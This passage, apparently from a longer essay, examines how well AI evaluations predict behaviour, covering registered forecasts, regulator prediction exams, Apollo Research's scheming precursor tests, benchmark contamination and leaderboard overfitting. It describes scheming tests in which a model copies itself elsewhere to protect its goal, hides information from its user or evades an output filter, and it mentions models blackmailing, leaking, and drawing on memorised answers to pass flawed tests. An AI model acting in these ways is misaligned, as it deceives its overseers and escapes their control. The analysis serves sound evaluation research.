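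Filing forecasts before release removes the most doubt, but it would have prevented the April improvements from counting for GPT-5.4. The researchers could instead have kept the March forecasts as their main test and saved the new simulation for the next model. Outsiders would then not need to ask what the team had heard about GPT-5.4, because the revised method would be tested on a model that nobody outside the company had used. However, the team would have to wait for that model, and may have thought of further improvements by then.

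### When a forecaster may change an input

A rule against all changes would have forced Williams and colleagues to keep testing a simulation they knew was unrealistic. The case suggests four conditions under which changing a registered forecast is legitimate.

A forecaster must make a blind forecast before seeing the outcome. By their own account, Williams and colleagues met this condition in April, but by only a day. A longer gap would have given other people time to examine the amendment and object before anyone knew whom it favoured, though it would not have made the forecasts more blind.

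She must also give a reason that would hold whatever the outcome. "The simulation used different software from the real product" qualifies, because she can establish it without knowing any rates for the new model. The stated reason for the April change, greater realism, also qualifies but is very general. The appendix doesn't list the individual repairs, so readers can't judge whether each was needed.

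The forecaster must record the change in a dated amendment, as Williams and colleagues did with the registration of 20 April and the appendix. The record should also list what stayed the same, as the appendix does, because a forecaster who can revise the prediction and the scoring rule together can make almost any forecast look good.

Finally, she must keep reporting the old version. Williams and colleagues give the overall results of the March forecasts, but their tables for individual categories contain only the April ones. The March forecasts still matter because they show how well the method supported OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.4, when a simulation run before release was all it had. The April forecasts are better evidence of how the revised method might do in future.

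Corrections made after the outcome is known can't meet the first condition, but refusing to make them would be worse. If the researchers had left 74 in the table, they would have published a number they knew was false. This correction is acceptable because anyone with GPT-5.2's records could have found the error without knowing any of GPT-5.4's rates. Deciding at the same stage that fabricated facts had been defined too broadly would have been different, because the only support for that decision would have been the judgement of researchers who already knew the result. Even when a correction is acceptable, the researchers have to publish the result with and without it, and they can no longer present the corrected version as a test they had fixed in advance.

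## Predicting one set of safety tests from another

OpenAI could compare its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with real use because it runs ChatGPT, but Williams and colleagues had to wait until after the release to do so. A regulator who must decide before a release needs an earlier check. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested one, which he calls a *prediction evaluation*, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024). A developer sees a model's results on one set of tests and predicts its results on a second set, which the developer is not allowed to run. A judge then grades the predictions against the actual results.

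The second set of tests stands in for real-world use. Users put a model in far more situations than any laboratory can test, so a developer always has to generalise from its tests. Chan argues that a developer that can't predict the results of the second set probably can't predict how the model will behave with the public either.

### An examination for developers

Chan imagines a licensing system in which developers need approval before they release certain high-risk models. After a developer submits a model and its test results, the examination has six steps:

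1. The regulator builds a second set of tests. They involve the same category of task as the developer's tests but can include a wider variety of inputs.
2. The regulator puts the developer in a monitored environment, where it can't run the new tests on the model.
3. The regulator describes the new tests in detail.
4. For each test, the regulator asks whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
5. The developer hands in its answers.
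6. The regulator compares the answers with what the model actually does.

These predictions are a priori if the developer makes them before anyone runs the new tests. Either the developer or the regulator could run the tests, but Chan notes that a developer might adjust the results to match its predictions. If the regulator runs them, the developer doesn't control the results.

Chan would take an accuracy near 50% as evidence that the developer poorly understands how its results generalise. The regulator might then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the developer predicts better.

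However, 50% is the right standard only if the model passes about half the tests. If it fails 90 out of 100, a developer that predicts failure every time is right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Chan also suggests a standard that avoids this problem. The developer would have to predict the results better than a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute.

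The regulator also has to decide how much the developer may know and do. Chan suggests describing the second set only in general terms or only in part, or providing fewer results from the first set. The regulator could also restrict the developer's time, computing power or access to the model. Without such limits, a developer could recreate the new tests and run them. But if the description is too vague, a developer that understands its model well may still fail because it misunderstood the tests. Chan adds that the limits must still allow accurate predictions about a well-understood model.

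Chan credits an earlier post, *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, in which Evan Hubinger considered the idea in 2023 and was sceptical. Hubinger pointed out that a developer could make a good forecast without understanding the model, by training a similar one and watching what it does. This matters less to a regulator who only wants accurate forecasts, and OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 used smaller models in much the same way. Hubinger's other objection is harder to answer. People most need to predict whether a model that has behaved well will turn on its developers once it can succeed. Nobody can stage that situation in advance, so a developer who predicts ordinary tests well may still be wrong about it.

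### Forecasters who play safe

A regulator will usually worry more about a developer who underestimates a dangerous ability than about one who overestimates it. It could penalise underestimates more heavily, but then developers would have a reason to predict danger even when they thought it unlikely. Suppose a developer loses five points for each dangerous task that it wrongly says the model will fail, and one point for each that it wrongly says the model will complete. It then does best by predicting success whenever it thinks the model's chance of completing the task is above one in six. The regulator would receive many warnings and could not tell which ones the developer thought likely to be right.

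Chan offers two remedies. The regulator could grade the reasoning behind each prediction, so that a vague argument for danger scores lower than a careful one, or it could penalise developers who consistently overestimate across several examinations. Grading the reasoning gives the judge more discretion, and finding a pattern takes many examinations. It might be simpler to ask for probabilities and score them with a rule that rewards honest forecasts, as Williams and colleagues did. The regulator could then be cautious when it decides on the licence.

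Chan doubts whether prediction evaluations are worthwhile. A developer who is unsure about a model could run more tests instead. If the model appears safe in all of them, the developer may be justified in trusting it, even if some of the results were surprising. This is a good argument against elaborate examinations with monitored rooms. It is a weaker argument against writing down a forecast before running tests that were already planned, because that takes little effort.

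He also worries that accuracy may hardly differ between developers or models. If nobody can predict safety test results well, one study could show that, and there would be little point in examining each developer separately.

### Apollo Research's early warnings

In *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, checked how well one set of its tests could predict another. Both sets concern *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with those of its developers or users. In May 2024 Apollo built tests of two abilities that a model would need for scheming, and used them to assess OpenAI's GPT-4o. It intended these tests as *precursors*, which models would pass before they acquired the dangerous ability itself. AI companies' safety policies often rely on such tests to give the companies time to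 prepare.

The first ability was reasoning about oneself. In one task, a model has to write an email containing a mild swearword, but a filter scrambles the word. The model has to notice this and remove the word from the filter's list. The second was theory of mind, or keeping track of what someone else knows. For example, a model orders supplies for a party at which the parents will learn their baby's sex. It reads the doctor's result and has to keep it from the user, which includes deleting two emails.

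In December 2024 Apollo Research released tests that measure scheming directly. A model receives a goal and then discovers that its developers or users want something else. One test checks whether the model will copy itself to another computer to protect its goal. All the tests come in easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

Apollo Research ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models and recorded how often each model succeeded. The comparison was open because the researchers had both sets of scores when they looked for a relationship between them.

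The researchers first tested whether precursor scores would have worked as an alarm for scheming. If the alarm sounds at a precursor score of 0.3 and a scheming score above 0.1 counts as dangerous, a model that scores 0.2 on the precursors and 0.4 on scheming is a miss, and a model that scores 0.5 and 0.05 is a false alarm. The researchers tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty. Some pairs produced few misses, but often for trivial reasons. In one example, the threshold for scheming was 0.85, so a model could scheme in 80% of its runs without counting as a miss. Many of the pairs that would have made a useful alarm produced misses, and Apollo Research judged the error rates "unacceptably bad" for high-risk cases.

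To give early warning, the precursor tests must also be ones that models do better on than the scheming tests of the same difficulty. Models mostly did better on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones.

Finally, the researchers fitted straight lines to predict scheming scores from precursor scores. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in scheming scores that the line accounts for. They describe the R² values as low, but report that easy precursors predicted easy scheming tests better than medium precursors predicted medium tests or hard precursors predicted hard ones.

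A model's general ability provides a baseline for these results. Precursor scores correlated at 0.816 with a published index of general intelligence. Scheming scores correlated with it at 0.412, which was not statistically significant, so the index alone predicts scheming scores with an R² of 0.17. A precursor suite would have to predict them better than that to be worth building, because anyone can look up the index.

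### Why the hard versions misled

The hard version of the filter task has no hints, so a model must realise by itself that something is altering its output. This hardly ever happens in normal work, and even very capable models often don't check for it and so score zero. A zero therefore doesn't show whether a model is far from having the ability or only needs to think of checking.

From the easy to the medium precursors, scores fell as expected in 75.9% of cases and rose in 8.3%. Far more scores stayed the same from medium to hard, because many models had already scored zero on the medium ones.

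Removing hints also affected the two sets differently. The hard self-exfiltration test still tells the model to achieve its goal "at all cost", which pushes it towards scheming, whereas the hard filter task doesn't push it towards the solution. The test meant to give early warning could therefore be harder than the behaviour it was meant to precede. A developer who relied on it might have seen only scores of zero and concluded that there was plenty of time before the behaviour emerged.

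### Why a poor fit in hindsight is informative

The precursors and the scheming tests each had three levels, so Apollo Research could compare nine pairings, as well as the combined scores. In 2024 it could not have known that the easy versions would work best, and the note points out that real predictions would have been worse. The best fit found in hindsight is therefore a rough upper limit on what the same method would have achieved in advance, and even that fit was too poor to use as an alarm.

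A good fit would have been much weaker evidence, because searching through many pairings can produce one by luck. With 22 models and two unrelated sets of scores, an R² of 0.18 or more occurs about 5% of the time. With nine independent pairings, the chance that at least one reaches it is 37%. Apollo Research's pairings overlap, so the chance would be lower, but the researchers also had hundreds of thresholds to choose from, which would raise it.

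*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong correlation that disappeared when the sample grew from seven models to 18. Among the first seven, models that more often avoided harmful tasks tended to be worse at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. The rank correlation was −0.64 with seven models and +0.02 with 18. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

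Before testing a final batch of models, they also predicted how a correlation would change. In the original 21 models, greater knowledge went with more blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, and the correlation between knowledge and good behaviour was −0.44. They predicted that the correlation over all models would lie between −0.20 and +0.25, and it was −0.16. This modestly supports their view that −0.44 was too strong, but the new figure included the original models, its margin of error still included −0.44, and no outside body had recorded when the prediction was made.

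An unfavourable open result is convincing only if the researchers would have welcomed a good fit and their data could have shown one. Apollo Research built both sets of tests, so it had reason to hope that the precursors worked. A critic of safety testing, by contrast, could have searched the same thresholds for the ones that gave the worst fit.

It is less clear whether the data could have revealed a good fit. Wang and colleagues calculate that, with about 20 models, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size was about 0.62 or more. Apollo Research had 22 models, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship, although an alarm for a dangerous ability requires a strong one.

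### Whether the scheming scores were a fair target

Apollo Research calls its analysis less rigorous than a published paper and warns against drawing broad conclusions from a few tasks. It also acknowledges that its scheming tests mix ability with inclination. A model that can scheme but is not inclined to scores zero, just like one that cannot. The precursors measured only ability, so they might have measured it accurately and still failed to predict the scores.

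Some of the evidence fits this explanation. General ability predicted the precursor scores much better than the scheming scores. *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (Apollo Research, 2025), published two weeks before the note, reported that more capable models schemed more often, but with large differences between tasks.

The tests do not measure inclination cleanly either, because their instructions push the model towards its goal. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, told Transformer in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that scheming requires a model to act of its own volition. A test that pushes the model hard shows that the behaviour is possible under pressure, and the amount of pressure is another input that testers can adjust.

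Scoring errors could also hide a relationship. If two abilities have a true correlation of 0.8, but half the variation in one score comes from unrelated errors, the observed correlation falls to about 0.57 and R² falls from 0.64 to 0.32. Running each test 100 times reduces random variation but does not correct a faulty scoring rule.

A 2026 forum post, *scheming evals mislead in both directions*, describes such faults in a community version of Apollo Research's tests. Some scenarios began with an empty file, which the scoring program counted as a violation before the model had done anything. This made OpenAI's o1 appear to scheme much more when it believed nobody was watching. Of the 712 runs affected, 676 were false positives, and the apparent effect disappeared after the correction. In another scenario, the program recorded Claude Opus 4.6 as acting against a harmful system in 12% of runs.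 The model had responded in every run, but mostly by objecting openly, and the program counted only secret sabotage. These faults do not show that Apollo Research's own scores were wrong, but they make a weak correlation harder to interpret.

Apollo Research recommends testing for the dangerous ability directly where possible, instead of testing for a precursor. This avoids having to predict the ability from a precursor, but it leaves less time to prepare, since scores on a direct test may stay at zero until the ability has arrived.

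### Which safety tests predict one another

Other researchers have since compared larger collections of tests, also after seeing the results. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, gave 12 models four safety tests for *agents*, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. AgentHarm measures whether a model carries out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether it obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in material it reads. ODCV-Bench measures whether it misbehaves to reach a target.

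The four rankings barely agreed. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ODCV-Bench but tied for the worst on AgentDojo, where every attack against it succeeded. Li and colleagues found a Kendall's W of 0.10, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and four unrelated rankings average about 0.25. Agreement was low partly because ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it could not rank those ten. Apollo Research's hard precursors had a similar problem.

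Results did carry over between similar tasks. AgentDojo tests attacks in several settings, including banking and travel, and models that were vulnerable in one were usually vulnerable in the others. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of whether models answer forbidden questions under a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The correlation was adjusted for differences in the models' knowledge, and its margin of error was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Some agreement is unsurprising, though, because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

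A shared label is a poor guide to whether two tests rank models similarly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge mostly ranked the models similarly. Among benchmarks labelled as tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. For the tests of refusal, reasoning and comprehension, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or a language model as judge, predicted agreement better than a shared label.

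A word like "bias" may cover several distinct behaviours, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. But a regulator who chose Chan's second set by its label could end up testing a developer on something the first set never measured.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, report much better predictions in a narrower setting. They trained five models on harmful medical advice or harmful advice about extreme sports, with many different training settings. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on that topic and on others, such as home repairs. The two rates roughly followed a line:

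Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the rate of unsafe answers on the training topic and q is the rate on another topic. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.6 for β, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 90%, the repair rate would rise to 61%.

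When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to all five models, R² was at least 0.9 for every pair of topics in their main analysis, which also covered flattery. They then left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the other four, and predicted the missing one. The typical R² stayed at 0.94 for flattery but fell to 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of 50 cases for unsafe advice, R² was negative, meaning the prediction was worse than using the missing model's own average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both topics, so the line was still useful, but it worked less well for a new model than the open fit had suggested.

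Even the lower figures come from favourable conditions. The same kind of training caused the behaviour in all the models, the same judge graded both topics, and only the topic changed. The rates also depended heavily on the grading rule. One rule counted 25.4% of the answers about medicine and repairs as unsafe and another counted 4.3% of the same answers, although the relationship between topics looked similar under both. A developer taking Chan's examination would therefore need to know the regulator's grading rule as well as its own model.

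## Private test sets and public leaderboards

The regulator in Chan's examination keeps the second set of tests from the developer. Similarly, organisers of AI competitions and benchmarks routinely withhold questions or answers so that developers can't tune their systems to them.

Organisers differ in what they hide. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, typically gives participants the test questions and hides the answers. Participants submit lists of answers, and a public leaderboard shows how each list scored on one part of the test. Kaggle uses the other part only for the final ranking. Organisers of many language-model benchmarks hide the questions as well. They still have to send the questions to the model, so a developer who runs the model on its own computers could in principle record them.

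Even a well-guarded test gives something away, because every score that a participant receives contains a little information about the hidden answers.

### How repeated testing inflates a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and 100 people answer it by tossing coins. On average they get 500 right. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical score falls from that average, is √(1,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 15.8 questions, or 1.58 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the best guesser scores about:

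50% + 2.5 × 1.58% ≈ 54%

The same person would expect to score 50% on 1,000 new questions, because the extra four points come entirely from picking the winner after seeing the scores.

More guessers raise the best score only slowly. With 10,000 of them it would be about 56%. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a general limit for submissions that participants fix before they see any scores. If there are k submissions and n questions, the probability that at least one score misses the submission's true accuracy by more than ε is at most:

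2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 questions and 100 submissions, this probability is 5% when ε is 6.4 percentage points. With 10,000 submissions, ε rises only to 8.0 points. The error grows roughly as √(log k / n) for k submissions and n questions, so an organiser can allow for many submissions by making the test somewhat longer.

This limit no longer holds when participants use earlier scores to choose later submissions. Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack that needs no knowledge of the subject:

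1. Submit k random answer sheets and note their scores.
2. Discard every sheet that scored below 50%.
3. Answer each question the way most of the remaining sheets did.

On a test of 1,000 questions, the sheets that survive the second step are right about 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. A majority vote across many of these sheets can score higher because they make different mistakes. The table shows the expected scores for different numbers of random sheets.

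| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote of the surviving sheets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% |

The excess over 50% in the last column grows like √(k/n), so submitting ten times as many sheets roughly triples it until the score nears its ceiling. The attacker has recovered the answers to these questions but would still get only 50% on new ones. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 questions, 4,000 of which determined the public score. Kaggle's scoring method heavily inflated the final submission's public score, but the submission's accuracy on the other 8,000 questions stayed near 50%. This is why Kaggle's final ranking is more trustworthy than its public leaderboard.

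According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), four competitions on ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests made of unfamiliar visual puzzles, had used the same 100 hidden tasks, and the organisers had reported roughly 10,000 scores on them. Random guessing would not work on these tasks, because each answer is a whole grid of colours. But with 100 times as many scores as tasks, the theory does not guarantee that the scores remain accurate. For the next version, the organisers planned to use one hidden set for scores during the competition and another for the final result.

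### Giving away less with each score

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, displays a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. It also rounds displayed scores to the nearest multiple of the margin. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and a participant's best score is 70%. A submission that gets 70.6% leaves the display at 70%, and one that gets 71.4% moves it to 71%.

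The participant can therefore see at most about 100 improvements, however many submissions she makes. The attack above fails because she can't tell which of her unsuccessful sheets were slightly better than chance. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the displayed best score grows no faster than about (log k / n)^(1/3), even if participants choose every submission based on earlier results. They also describe a version without a preset margin, which requires the new submission to beat the old one by more than one standard error of the difference between them.

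They tried this version on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition about photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition. The Ladder could not show much benefit there, because little overfitting had occurred. It also depends on participants not opening extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

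Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, address the same problem in data analysis. In their opening experiment, a researcher has 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 held out, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. She looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the training examples and keeps those that correlate in the same direction in the held-out set. A classifier built from 500 of them appears to be more than 63% accurate on the held-out set, although nothing can predict a coin toss. She had used the held-out set only to double-check each attribute, but those checks made it useless for testing the classifier.

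Their solution, a *reusable holdout*, puts a program between the researcher and the held-out data. She submits a figure she measured on the training data, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program compares it with the same figure on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program returns her own figure, so she learns only that they are close. If they disagree, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. The program stops answering after a fixed number of disagreements. In the coin-toss experiment, this kept the reported accuracy close to 50%. When Dwork and colleagues added 20 attributes that did predict the label, the researcher still found a good classifier.

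The method needs a training set that resembles the held-out one. Developers of language models often have no such set, because they train on general text and the organiser writes the test separately. A public sample of the benchmark could serve instead, but only if the organiser chose it at random. If the public questions were easier, scores on the two sets would differ for that reason alone and soon exhaust the budget.

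### Less overfitting than feared

Studies of older machine-learning tests found that reuse did much less damage than the theory permits. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Participants had repeatedly checked their progress against the public part of each test, while Kaggle had used the private part only once, for the final ranking. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

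Other researchers rebuilt two famous image-recognition tests, following the original procedures as closely as possible. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that accuracy fell markedly on the new images and concludes that they were probably slightly harder. If years of tuning to the old images had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. Instead, the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one on the new test. An earlier study of a smaller test, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), also found that tuning models on the test error had not led to overfitting.

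Blum and Hardt offer a plausible explanation. Participants who use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest submission clearly beats their previous best are unknowingly following the Ladder's rule. The √(k/n) error arises only if someone combines many small differences in score, and most participants were presumably trying to build a good classifier instead.

These studies are reassuring about the reuse of a test by people who receive only scores. They are less informative about current language models, whose training data may contain the questions and answers. They provide little evidence about leaderboards that let a company choose which of its scores to publish.

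### Choosing which scores to publish

On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models, users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into a rating that depends on which opponents a model beats and how often. Hiding the names prevents users from favouring a company, but it doesn't restrict what the company does with the result.

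*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It reports that the arena's operators let a few companies test unreleased variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. In one month before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private variants in the arena.

As with the coin-tossers, if 27 variants are equally good and chance typically moves each rating by 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. In practice some variants really are better, and choosing the best one is ordinary product development. Only the part of its lead that comes from luck misleads the public. The operators could remove that part by counting only votes collected after the company has made its choice.

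Fresh votes would not help if the company released a different model from the one it tested. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed the leaderboard version matched the one customers could use.

Private testing also gives companies examples of what users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the arena's data. The researchers also trained models on different mixtures of data, and increasing the share of arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may carry over to other uses, but ArenaHard can't measure how much because its prompts are similar to the arena's.

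The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and believed its models appeared in too few comparisons. They raised this with the operators in November 2024, and the operators responded the next month with a public policy promising a consistent sampling rate across models. Singh and colleagues say that disparities continued. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as letting users try models still in development. They would limit it to, for example, three variants at a time and have the operators permanently publish every score, so that readers could adjust for the number of attempts.

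### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Epoch AI created it with funding from OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tests. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the questions. Other developers needed OpenAI's written permission to see any problems or solutions, apart from a few problems that Epoch made public.

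Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. No evidence here suggests that it did, but outsiders had to trust both organisations on this, just as they had to trust that nobody on OpenAI's forecasting team had looked at the real rates for GPT-5.4.

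The 50 held-out problems provide a partial check. If an OpenAI model did much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, it might have learned from those solutions. But the check would miss small effects. For a model that solves about half the problems, chance alone would often produce a gap of 8 percentage points between a set of 50 and a set of 250, so only a gap of 15 points or more would stand out. The comparison also works only if the two sets are equally difficult. And since OpenAI had all the questions, the held-out set could not rule out training on similar problems.

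Withholding the problems also meant that few people could find mistakes in them. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version a month later, 19 months after announcing the benchmark. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

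Users of a public test can look up the official answer and complain when a model's correct answer receives no credit, but most FrontierMath users saw only the score. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's collection of Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections generally raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The old version was therefore a better guide to which model was ahead than to how much mathematics the models could do. Anyone who had forecast a score on the old version would also need a rule, preferably agreed in advance, for which version counts.

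Epoch could reduce this problem without publishing the whole test. It could pay mathematicians who didn't help write the problems to solve a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, then publish how often their answers differed from the official ones. It could also publish old problems as it replaces them, so that outsiders could check the quality of those problems.

### When the answers are in the training data

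SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test from the forecasts above, has the opposite weakness. Its 500 tasks come from public repositories, where anyone can read the bug report and the programmer's solution. The test withholds the solution, but the model's training data may have included it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether models had already seen the benchmark's tasks. For each task, GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could vary its approach over 15 turns to get them to recall the details. Each model reproduced the original solution or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 knew the solutions and might have given them away in its questions, so OpenAI used another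 model to check the strongest cases for such leaks.

The audit also found faults in the test. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% had serious flaws. Some required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, for instance, and others checked for repairs it hadn't asked for. Because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for o3, this percentage does not apply to the whole test. The flawed tasks still make up about 82 of the test's 500 tasks, or 16%.

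A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%. Scoring higher would require guessing what the flawed tests required or having prior exposure to the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned an unstated requirement learned from the software's release notes. A faulty test can therefore reveal exposure in training, because a model has few other ways to reach an answer that can't be worked out from the question.

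Given the 84% figure, an uncontaminated model could hardly reach the scores of 85% and 88% forecast for 2025, described earlier, however skilled it was. The forecasters may also have overestimated progress in AI.

Publishing the benchmark did not lead to a quick correction. Three engineers had reviewed each SWE-bench Verified task at the start, but OpenAI's audit came 18 months after it released the benchmark, nearly as long as FrontierMath's errors lasted. Publication does let readers inspect OpenAI's examples and judge whether the tests are unfair. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found much less contamination. It later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

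### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

Even when the questions and answers are secret, the evaluator can still choose how to run the model. ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the ARC series, shows how much this can matter. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. If a human completes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level.

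*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out who may see the games:

| Set | Number of games | Who has access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 25 | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 55 | The organisers, who use it to test companies' models over the internet |
| Fully private | 55 | The organisers and a very small number of partners, for the official competition |

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, leaves results on public games off its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. It also discounts systems built specifically for this kind of game, even if their builders have never seen the hidden games. A score achieved with a harness full of advice on how to play would partly measure the skill of whoever wrote the advice.

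In an early trial, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three games, then ran the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. With one harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* does not list either game among the three used for development, so the example seems to show that the harness worked on one new game and failed on another, which the researchers could not have learned from the original three. The paper instead interprets it as evidence that gains on seen games do not carry over to unseen ones.

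The official ARC-AGI-3 harness is deliberately simple. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that it was too simple for the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game afresh. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI instead used two settings from its own products, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised long conversations. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

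This was an open comparison, because OpenAI found these settings by studying a disappointing result and measured the improvement on 25 public games. But OpenAI already used the settings in ChatGPT, and they contained no advice about the games, so they were much less likely than a harness written for the test to fit only those games.

A better check came in September, when ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for its standard harness and for a "Provider Adapter", which keeps the model's reasoning and shortens long conversations as OpenAI designed. The model's reasoning effort could also vary.

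| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are each the best of six scores, and they come from different levels of effort. Picking the best score hardly affects the 99.9% figure, because all six scores with the adapter are close together. At every level of effort, adding the adapter changed the score more than any change of effort did among the scores with the adapter. The games were not public, so OpenAI could not simply have tuned the settings on them, although ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk of leaks whenever it sends the semi-private games to a company's model.

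TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. This like-for-like comparison still shows a very large improvement.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models through the same simple interface. This isn't perfectly neutral, since a model trained to keep its reasoning loses more when a harness discards it. The adapter results better indicate what customers would get from a product that uses OpenAI's settings.

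### Keeping elicitation honest

Many safety decisions depend on what a model could do at its best. Someone who wants to misuse a model can spend months improving the prompts and tools after its release. If an evaluator tests the model's hacking ability with a poor harness and reports that it fails, that finding may be wrong as soon as someone builds a better harness. For these decisions, elicitation is part of the measurement, and an evaluator who leaves it out will probably underestimate the danger. On ARC-AGI-3, testing without the adapter would have hidden more than a third of the possible score.

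But trying many harnesses brings back the problem of the lucky coin-tosser. Suppose an evaluator tries 40 harnesses on 100 hacking tasks, and the model's true success rate is 38% with each harness. If the results vary independently, the highest score will be about 48%, and an evaluator who reports it will overstate the danger.

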